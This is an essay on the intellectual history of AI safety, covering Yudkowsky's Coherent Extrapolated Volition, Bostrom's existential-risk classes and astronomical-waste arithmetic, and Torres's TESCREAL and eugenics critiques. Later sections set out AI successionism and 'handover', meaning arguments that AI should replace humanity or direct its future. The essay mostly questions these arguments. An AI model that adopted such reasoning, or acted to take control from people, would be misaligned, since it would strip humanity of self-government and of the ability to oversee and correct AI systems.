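By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed what a safe superintelligence should do. He didn't want to write a list of values, because people have hundreds of drives and any list would omit most of them. A machine that followed ten good principles would ignore everything else people care about.

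*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would do what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's decision, and used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He wanted the machine to follow people's volitions, and to work them out by changing its model of a person in four ways.

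| Change to the model | What it corrects | Effect on Fred |
|---|---|---|
| He knows more | Mistakes of fact | He asks for box B |
| He thinks faster | Clumsy reasoning | He finds a simpler way to reach a banana |
| He is more the person he wishes he were | Impulses he disowns | He no longer wants to kill Steve, whom he hates, because he believes hatred never justifies killing |
| He has grown up farther together with others | The effects of thinking alone | His views develop through contact with other people |

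The machine would do this for everyone alive. Nobody's future opinions are fully predictable, so it would predict a range of possible wishes for each person. Yudkowsky called the width of that range "spread". He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

Next the machine would look for wishes that people agree on. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a simple majority vote. He gave no formula, but as a rough illustration, if 60 people each care one unit about something and ten people each care ten units about preventing it, the totals are 60 for and 100 against.

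The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. The machine shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, it should stop safely rather than guess.

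Even then the machine would not impose a permanent order. Its first major task would be to work out what humanity wanted to replace it with, which might be a better version of itself, a constitution, or nothing. Yudkowsky thought the programmers didn't need to get every detail right, because everything after the first step was open to revision. He was revising the plan himself, and within two days of writing the essay he doubted that his rules about strength of agreement belonged in the first step.

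### Why this was meant to be fair

The programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky defended this by imagining an objector called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Other people might advise the programmers to ignore Dennis and favour them instead. Yudkowsky therefore promised to delete advisers' names from their advice before reading it, so that what remained would have to be a general policy.

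Yudkowsky then imagined that members of al-Qaeda were building the first superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt American values would be pointless, but they might accept advice to distrust their present opinions, ask what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone in the calculation. They would give an American atheist the same advice for the same reason, and Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow it himself.

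He seems to have meant this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said he hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally vanish when people no longer needed it. He added that he was not allowed to program that hope into the machine.

The programmers would still have some power. Yudkowsky acknowledged that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different futures. If the first result was unacceptable, he would allow the programmers at most three attempts. He put their influence over the future at about 1.6 bits, the information needed to choose among three outcomes. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance, might look at the result and answer only yes or no.

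### One client

Yudkowsky considered a machine that would serve each person's volition separately, but he wanted to start with one that served humanity as a whole. This was mainly because a collective can choose to split up into individuals, whereas people who each have their own permanent rules may have no way to agree on changing the system. He also worried that, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, a machine that developed only what was already in the baby's mind might turn the baby into something its parents would not recognise.

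If the machine serves humanity as a single client, some people can lose out. Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was troubled that 80% of humanity might vote to take away the rights of the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible. But he answered that the machine would have to learn from somebody which rights were inalienable, and that if the programmers wrote the list, they would be taking over the world. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

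This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can be given rights to uphold without a person writing them, but it is a weaker defence of leaving them out. People who lose under an ordinary constitution can argue, campaign, go to court and try to amend it. Yudkowsky thought that a machine that argued with humanity, or even showed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should develop their own philosophies. The Dutch families whom an algorithm scored for fraud couldn't see their results either. Yudkowsky expected people to vote directly once they had grown wise enough, but until then they would have no way to contest the machine's account of what they really wanted.

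The other obvious objection is that people disagree. Yudkowsky expected much disagreement to disappear as people corrected their mistakes and overcame impulses they already disliked. He also thought that hatreds, such as those between some Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

This works for hatred but not for every conflict. Two missionaries may both love humanity and therefore each want everyone to join their own church. Learning more may settle the matter if one is wrong about a fact, but if they disagree about what makes a life good, their wishes may remain incompatible however much they learn. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since the machine could return the answer that "humanity doesn't want anything coherent" and shut down. But shutting down is safe only if nobody else is about to launch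 a worse machine, and his strategy assumed that somebody would be.

He also didn't want people to spend much time on such questions. He told members of SL4, a mailing list he had set up, that before arguing about what the machine would decide they would have to donate to the institute, either $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. The joke had a serious reason behind it. The result of the debate would make no difference to a machine that didn't do what its builders intended, so the technical problem came first. But the joke also made the question of whom a superintelligence should serve look like a hobby that got in the way of the engineering.

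In his 2001 reply to Joy, Yudkowsky had said that humanity lacked the unity to refuse a technology, yet in 2004 he proposed to run the world on what humanity would agree about. The two claims fit together awkwardly but don't contradict each other, because Joy needed agreement among real governments and Yudkowsky needed it only among improved models of people. He thought the political problem of reaching agreement was too hard for people to solve together, so he proposed that a machine solve it for them.

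### Upheaval and paradise

The idea of a machine that ends history and grants humanity's deepest wishes has reminded many readers of religion. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), a study of popular writing on robots and artificial intelligence. Like Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, these writers feel ill at ease in the present world and expect a sudden transformation to replace it with a perfect one. They expect believers to enter it in new bodies, which in the modern version are machines that hold copies of their minds. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* makes the comparison less politely, repeating the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" and placing Yudkowsky among those who "feared the day of judgment".

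Plenty of material supports this reading. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and admitted that he might like to become one. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence offering everyone on Earth a choice between staying behind and moving into a computer, with each person receiving a six-billionth of the Solar System. He called the outcome he hoped for "apotheosis", which means becoming a god.

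But a forecast can resemble an old story and still be true. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to burst is predicting a flood that only those who listen will survive. People in the valley should inspect the dam, because they would learn nothing about its condition by comparing the engineer to Noah. The resemblance is a good reason to examine the evidence more closely, since people may believe an appealing story too easily.

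The comparison also fits Yudkowsky less well over time. God guarantees the happy ending in an apocalypse, but the most likely ending in the 2004 essay is a disaster in which a machine trained to make people smile covers the Solar System with tiny smiley faces and kills everyone, including the virtuous. He insisted that the machine was not a god and that nobody owed its judgments any respect.

The singularity story's focus on one decisive moment may have influenced what people paid attention to more than what they believed. If everything depends on the moment somebody switches on the first superintelligence, the years before it are only preparation, any harm AI does in those years looks minor, and gradual measures such as inspections or liability laws seem irrelevant. People who have prepared for that moment may be badly prepared if powerful AI arrives in stages, through many companies, with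 chances to correct mistakes along the way.

### Was stopping unthinkable?

*Creating Friendly AI* devotes several pages to relinquishment, the idea of stopping AI, but it is unclear whether Yudkowsky gave it a fair hearing. The policy chapter opens by describing people who "flinch away" from new technology, and it later attributes relinquishment to an emotional need to do something. He had held much the same view of technology's critics as a boy. He also defined relinquishment of AI as preventing anyone from ever building it, whereas Friendly AI only had to offer better odds than the alternatives.

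But his central argument doesn't depend on his upbringing. A country that gives up a valuable technology risks handing it to a rival, and many people with no interest in the Singularity believe that about weapons. Brown had asked the Extropians in 1998 why anyone should build a superintelligence at all, so the group's assumptions didn't stop its members from raising the question.

Yudkowsky next decided to finish the theory of Friendly AI before building anything. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he realised, in about 2002, that he had gone six years without properly revising his plans and had to say "I'm not ready". He also considered other routes. In December 2002 he said he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence if somebody put up at least $100 million a year, but he thought too few people cared, and meanwhile computers kept getting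 faster.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay. He thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in being first to build a machine that would destroy everything. Yudkowsky said that a researcher had to forget about rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required.

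Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to act in a race, but both expected others to keep racing. Drexler's strategy had combined taking the lead with building defences. Legg kept the first part and Yudkowsky the second, and by 2008 it was doubtful that one group could do both.

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and kept working on theory. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a MIRI representative explained that technical research interested academics much more than strategic work, which other organisations had taken up. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky what he would do with unlimited authority. He listed economic and government reforms, and only at the end suggested a Manhattan Project on an island for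 AI research, which would concentrate the research rather than end it.

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban in 2023. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposal was nearly the same as Joy's, and it depended on the collective "we" that Yudkowsky had told Joy did not exist.

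Someone with the same upbringing eventually reached the opposite conclusion, so the inheritance can't have made stopping unthinkable. It may have delayed the idea, but circumstances had also changed. Large companies, rather than lone hackers, had built the most capable systems, in data centres that inspectors can find and with specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Yudkowsky's old argument about computing power still applies, which limits what a ban can do. If researchers keep getting the same ability out of fewer chips, governments will have to forbid smaller and smaller collections of them.

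It's also doubtful that an earlier campaign would have succeeded. Joy made the case for stopping in the year the institute opened. He was a well-known executive with a large audience and belonged to no singularitarian group, but governments did not take up his proposal for AI.

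## Transhumanism and the meaning of existential risk

Bill Joy wanted people to give up certain technologies permanently. Two years later, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counted a permanent end to technological progress as a catastrophe in itself. It defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term became central to AI safety, and most of the controversy about it concerns the word "potential".

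### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom arrived at his definition by sorting risks on two scales. The first is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or all of humanity. The second is whether the victims could recover, and he called a risk endurable if they could and terminal if they could not. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A genocide that destroys a people is terminal but local. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

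He then divided existential disasters into four classes and defined three of them by reference to posthumanity, a society of beings who, through technology, have much greater abilities and live much longer than people do now.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence |
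| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, "technological arrest" |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but contains very little of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over, or a small group imposes its values through the first superintelligence |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value | Evolution erodes those values, or hostile aliens conquer it |

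The influence of transhumanism is clearest in the category of risks Bostrom called "crunches". If enhancing people turned out to be too difficult, and ten billion healthy, free people lived with roughly today's technology for the next million years, his scheme would class the outcome as technological arrest, an existential disaster, though many people would call it a triumph. Bostrom recognised this consequence and attributed it to how he had defined his terms, writing that without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil".

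Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate anyone's thinking. He also supported strict temporary limits on dangerous nanotechnology. A pause is compatible with his scheme because only a permanent stop counts as a crunch.

He also left the meaning of "desirable" open. If it means desirable for people alive today, he observed, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He called this a profound problem about values and did not try to resolve it.

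### The movement's family tree

Bostrom's paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the paper could become a white paper for the institute. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal. In it he borrowed Drexler's idea of an "active shield" against nanotechnology. He explained what he meant by probability in terms of the odds on an idea futures market, adding that only a fool would bet on human extinction. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

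*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who went looking for a herb that would make him immortal. It continues with Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 described man as the shaper of his own being, and Condorcet, who wondered whether the human lifespan had any fixed limit. Bostrom traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment, and thinks it has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche.

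The movement claimed some of these predecessors in retrospect, since people can want a longer life without having read about Gilgamesh. Bostrom's account of the twentieth century is better evidence of where the movement's attitudes came from. He writes that after the crimes of the Nazis and Stalin, many optimistic futurists distrusted collective plans for changing society and put their hopes in space travel, medicine and computers. The New Communalists also preferred technology to politics, but they were responding to different disasters.

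In 2002 Bostrom cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a crunch, and his later reading of the novel helps to explain the category. In the novel, a government breeds and drugs people into contentment. Bostrom thinks the horror is that these people cannot develop, though the novel is often taken as a warning against re-engineering human beings. He points out that nobody in it uses technology to increase human abilities, and that its rulers restrict science to keep society stable.

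Transhumanism therefore explains some of the classes better than others. People outside the movement had feared human extinction for decades. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. But few people outside the movement would have listed a failure to become posthuman alongside nuclear war. Even within it, this view may have been unusual. A former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+* recalled in an interview for Mindplex that between 2007 and 2010 people in the movement talked mostly about longer lives and other enhancements.

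### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated what humanity loses by waiting to settle the universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He used estimates that machinery around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Together, these figures imply that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

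His smaller estimate counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. With ten billion around each star, there would be 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, even though these figures seem to justify the fastest possible technological progress. He reasoned that delay only shortens the future that extinction would remove entirely.

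Let *p* be the chance that humanity reaches this future, *T* the number of years it could last, and *d* the delay before it begins. If every year is equally good, the expected value is *p* × (*T* − *d*). Suppose that *T* is a billion years, *p* is 0.99 and there is no delay, which gives an expected 990 million years. A safety measure that raised *p* to 1 but delayed the start by ten million years would give the same expected value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A lower initial chance justifies a longer delay, and going from 0.50 to 0.51 would be worth nearly 20 million years.

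On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by just one chance in a hundred million. The argument gives people who hope to fill the universe with life a strong reason to go slowly. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use Bostrom's title phrase for the cost of never settling the universe, whereas he meant the cost of settling it late.

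The calculation depends on several premises, including total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so that an additional happy person makes the world better. Bostrom noted that less demanding views would also support the calculation, provided that some important part of what is good adds up in this way.

If morality instead concerns only people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom placed this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come first. He added that if some of those people might live long enough to share in a cosmic future, perhaps because of a singularity, they have an enormous amount to gain. They would have to survive until it begins, so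 concern for living people can be a reason for speed as well as safety, whereas concern for future people is a reason to wait.

Another premise is that future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom allowed for "some degree" of discounting, but a constant rate of 1% a year would overturn his result. The whole billion-year future would be worth about as much as a single undiscounted century, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only one or two years. But there is a good reason to reject such a rate, which implies that one death today matters as much as about 20,000 deaths in a thousand years.

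People must also be able to reduce the risk and to tell which actions reduce it. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, which still justifies a delay of 200,000 years. If the odds are even, it justifies no delay at all, so the conclusion can depend on a small difference between two guesses. Even the direction of an effect can be hard to know. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* warned about the dangers of AI, but it also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, which develops AI.

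Finally, the case for accepting delay in exchange for safety depends on the safety lasting. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to survive only about 10,000 years, and removing the danger from one century would be worth a delay of about 100 years. Bostrom's view that humanity may be approaching "a critical phase" suggests he expected the danger to be concentrated in a shorter period, but this is a forecast and doesn't follow from utilitarianism.

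### What the ranking can hide

Bostrom's argument is an early and unusually strong version of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. He wrote that for standard utilitarians, priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. His 2002 paper had proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster.

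Suppose a government can either prevent a war that would certainly kill 100 million people or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If the future could contain 10²³ people, reducing the risk saves 100 billion lives on average, a thousand times as many as preventing the war. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction almost always takes priority over preventing harm that humanity can recover from.

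Bostrom described the world wars, AIDS and the worst epidemics as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. He also called them tragic and insisted that an endurable risk isn't necessarily acceptable. But that qualification has little influence when people rank risks by size to decide where to spend money. The Dutch families whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud would rank near the bottom.

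Whether a disaster is recoverable also depends on who has to recover. Bostrom lists the annihilation of several Native American nations as an example of a local, terminal disaster. Those nations did not recover from it, though humanity as a whole did.

Very high stakes can also justify extreme measures. Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without enough regulation, other countries might have to attack it first. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary and perhaps to compensate the people of the country they attacked. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centres follows similar reasoning. The harm done by a strike is small compared with the future it protects, provided the danger is real. But a strike based on a mistaken forecast would start a war for nothing, and an argument based on the size of the future gives forecasters little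 reason to doubt themselves.

Longtermists can reply that a ranking shows where the next dollar should go, and that nobody is proposing to spend every dollar on preventing extinction. In 2002 Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks, and a subject that neglected could deserve more money even if other causes deserved no less. Recoverable harms also matter to longtermists if they make a war or a tyranny more likely. But on that reasoning, harm to people now matters only indirectly, and a family facing a false accusation could reasonably say that the harm to them matters whatever it leads to.

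### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the definition of existential risk reveals what AI safety was originally for. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) describes Torres's time as an active member from 2009 to 2019. Torres therefore knows the people involved directly, though former members can judge a movement too harshly or too leniently.

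Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly "pro-extinctionist". The movement's founders wanted to create a posthuman species and spread it through the universe. They needed superintelligence to do this, but it might also kill everyone. A ban would avoid that danger but would also prevent the future they wanted, and Bostrom had defined existential risk in a way that made this loss a catastrophe too. Since alignment is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman utopia.

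In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) expects ordinary people to die out soon after posthumans come to run the world, even if nobody planned it. Torres argues that ordinary people would be useless in such a world and would take up resources that posthumans could use.

Torres is right that permanent failure to become posthuman is a catastrophe in Bostrom's 2002 scheme, but mistaken to equate "potential" with one particular utopia. A student's potential includes becoming a doctor, a musician or a farmer. An accident that rules out all of these destroys that potential, but choosing medicine over music doesn't. "Shrieks", one of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, include posthuman worlds that reflect only the values of whoever owned or designed the first superintelligence. If a small group forced the utopia Torres describes on everyone else, Bostrom could therefore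 count it as an existential disaster.

Bostrom's range of acceptable futures is not neutral, because all of them involve becoming posthuman. He excludes a lasting, contented human world, which many people would choose. But he doesn't require posthumans to live as software in planet-sized computers, and his argument about astronomical waste also works with biological humans.

A different weakness in Torres's argument is that preventing a catastrophe doesn't have to mean achieving a utopia. A machine could design a vaccine and then switch itself off without causing either one. The inference works only if the first superintelligence decides the whole future. Yudkowsky believed something close to this, so the argument fits him much better than it fits a researcher trying to stop a chatbot from lying. But even his 2004 plan allowed for the machine to discover that humanity wanted something else,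 or nothing coherent.

"Extinction" can also refer to two very different events. Everyone could be killed, or people could gradually choose longer lives and better memories until their descendants no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*, which would end the species without killing anybody. Julian Huxley imagined "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Some transhumanists want humans and posthumans to live side by side. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it implausible.

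Torres may be right about that. Bostrom himself warned the Extropians in 1999 that competition might favour selfish machines that would exterminate humanity. But predicting that somebody's plan will end in extinction doesn't show that they favour extinction. Torres also offers some evidence about intentions, quoting Yudkowsky as once asking whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. The question is unsettling, but one remark is weak evidence of a whole field's purpose.

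### The deaths of people now living

Some defenders of the field point to later definitions that don't specify what a good future would be. Bostrom (2009) redefined existential disaster without mentioning posthumanity. This is weak evidence of a change, because the general definition of 2002 hadn't mentioned it either, and the term appeared in the descriptions of the four classes of existential risk. A more important change came when Bostrom began to write about "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, which ordinary humans could in principle achieve.

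Permanent stagnation still counts as a catastrophe on this later view. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, finds the same attitude in a recent open letter by Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist writer. Alexander wrote that banning superhuman AI forever would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He also wanted scientists to have the time they need to solve alignment, so he was not objecting to a delay.

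A stronger reply to Torres is that many researchers' concern about AI doesn't depend on any view about the far future. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, argues that AI can far surpass human ability, that it will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be wrong, and that this would be lethal. Someone who hates the idea of posthumans can accept every step. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) quotes a former Anthropic researcher who warned of a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future".

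Torres's academic work helps explain why these appeals are enough. In a journal article on extinction by superintelligence, Torres distinguishes "equivalence views" from "further-loss views". On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the harm people suffer as it happens. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of everything that will never exist afterwards. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste needs a further-loss view, but people can object to AI killing those alive today on an equivalence view alone.

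With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has suggested 10% within twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, which would mean 830 million. At one chance in a million, the expected number falls to 8,300, and other causes would have a stronger claim to priority unless future generations also counted. How much longtermism matters in practice therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is. People who think the danger is large can make preventing it their priority without considering the far future.

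This reply does not refute Torres's historical claim, which concerns the field as first conceived. But it means someone can work on alignment today without wanting or expecting the posthuman future Bostrom had in mind.

### Successors and handovers

By 2026 the idea that AI should replace humanity had open supporters, known as AI successionists. They see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it would be wrong to hold it back or bind it to human values, even if people die out. Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a "worthy successor" on his podcast. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* introduces an interview with the British cosmologist about his belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence.

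In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) presents the case for AI succeeding humanity, which he once believed and now rejects but still finds compelling. The argument is that people are organic machines, that no law of nature makes them permanently superior to other machines, and that an AI could redesign its own body and mind far more freely than humans can. Faggella adds a moral claim, that people have a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. In October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

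Bostrom's general definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include a machine civilisation. If AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation full of knowledge, friendship and joy, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived, perhaps with its potential intact. The definition therefore doesn't clearly count this outcome as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the "bangs", but in his example it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, which hardly anyone would value. To explain why the happier machine civilisation would also be a disaster, he would need a further premise, such as that the survival of human beings matters in itself. This gap in the definition supports Torres's suspicion better than the argument about utopia does.

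Successionists also share the idea behind the crunches. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online critique, quotes Faggella's complaint that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. It attributes the appeal of such ideas partly to the discomfort of working on a technology that might destroy humanity, since believing that replacement is good makes the work easier to justify. This may be true of some believers, but it doesn't answer Shapiro's arguments.

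Successionists oppose alignment, which they would have less reason to do if it already led to the replacement they want. Torres answers that the two sides disagree only about which kind of posthuman should take over, transformed people or entirely new machines, and worries that attention to successionists makes everyone else look harmless. But the difference could determine whether people who want to remain as they are survive. In the future Yudkowsky described in 2001, people could choose to stay behind, whereas Faggella wants humanity to step aside.

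In *Handing over humanity*, a critical account of opinion in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reports that successionism seems uncommon and that most people there want humanity to survive. She is more worried about "handover", in which people survive but let an AI direct their future. Alexander has defended a version of this, provided people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that, and how most of humanity would consent. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

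Some critics already encounter the issue in ordinary life. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes feeling the same way about Musk's and Alexander's remarks as about a speaker whose slides Anthropic's Claude had obviously written.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei and the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among the people at AI companies who reject handover. Barak wants people to keep control by monitoring AI systems and using aligned ones to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set the limit. Williams doubts that Amodei rejects handover, citing Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

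People could hand control to AI without anyone dying, and the resulting civilisation might be richer than any they could run themselves. The handover would still be an existential catastrophe if self-government is part of humanity's potential, as Teslo's objection suggests. Applying Bostrom's definition to this case requires an account of which futures are desirable, a question he left open in 2002.

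Mowshowitz thinks the other plans for living with superintelligence are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. That leaves the option of not building it. Longtermists could accept a very long delay. By Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting a thousand years would lose one millionth of a billion-year future, though waiting forever would lose all of it.

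## The charge that the field descends from eugenics

Torres has criticised the posthuman ideal for its origins as well as for where it might lead. In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", Torres and Gebru argued that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Other critics have since made the same accusation against AI safety. The charge is serious because governments sterilised people against their will in the name of eugenics.

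### Huxley's two histories

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Either policy would take many generations to change a population. The second wave began in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it possible in theory to alter people within a single generation. In a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the main difference between the waves is the method.

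Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Torres points out in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. He took that post after publishing the essay, so he had not abandoned eugenics by the time he wrote about transcending humanity. *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes him as the personification of the link between eugenics, genetics and modern evolutionary theory.

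Torres thinks eugenics led to transhumanism. Someone who believes careful breeding could produce the best possible human beings may well ask why anyone should stop at human beings. The two ideas are similar in that both aim to improve human abilities deliberately. But Max More started *Extropy* three decades after Huxley's essay and cared a great deal about free markets, so later transhumanists may have taken little from Huxley apart from the word "transhumanism".

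Huxley's views were also common among scientists of his time. *The Bare Replacement* uses the archives of the American Eugenics Society, among others, to document strong support for eugenic practices among geneticists and bioethicists after the Second World War. Medical genetics therefore shares some of this ancestry but has not produced a plan to build superintelligence, so ancestry alone cannot explain that plan.

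Transhumanists would add that they want individuals to choose enhancements freely, whereas first-wave eugenicists wanted the state to decide who had children. Philosophers call the voluntary kind "liberal eugenics". Torres accepts the distinction but doubts that it would last in practice. If most parents in a town selected embryos for high test scores, a couple who would rather not might feel they had to, because their child would compete with the others for university places. Nobody would have forced them, but they would have less freedom than the word "choice" suggests. This is a good objection to embryo selection, but it has little to do with AI.

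Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, one of AI safety's founding texts, provides more direct evidence because it includes a worry that first-wave eugenicists would have recognised. He noted that intellectually talented people seemed to have fewer children in some places, and that over a very long time humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He added that IQ scores had been rising, and that technology would probably make the question irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect. This fear was one item on a long list, and his argument about AI does not depend on it.

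In 1996 Bostrom also emailed the Extropians' mailing list, claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes being appalled to find the email. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 and repudiated it. Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence.

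The contacts that Gebru and Torres describe did exist, but some are much closer than others. The link between transhumanism and AI safety is direct, because transhumanists founded the field's first organisations. The link between those transhumanists and first-wave eugenics is looser, and consists mostly of Julian Huxley, the word "transhumanism" and a general ambition to improve humanity.

### Seven movements in one bundle

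Gebru and Torres treat seven movements as one because, in their view, each grew out of earlier ones. In Truthdig, Torres links them as follows.

| Movement | Central idea | Link to the others, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to surpass their biological limits | The "backbone" of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Reason and technology will bring perpetual progress | The first organised transhumanist movement |
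| Singularitarianism | A Singularity will transform the world | A variation on transhumanism |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its modern manifesto |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better | Yudkowsky, another former Extropian, founded its website |
| Effective altruism | Evidence can show how to do the most good | Rationalists turned their methods on ethics |
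| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously | It emerged from effective altruism |

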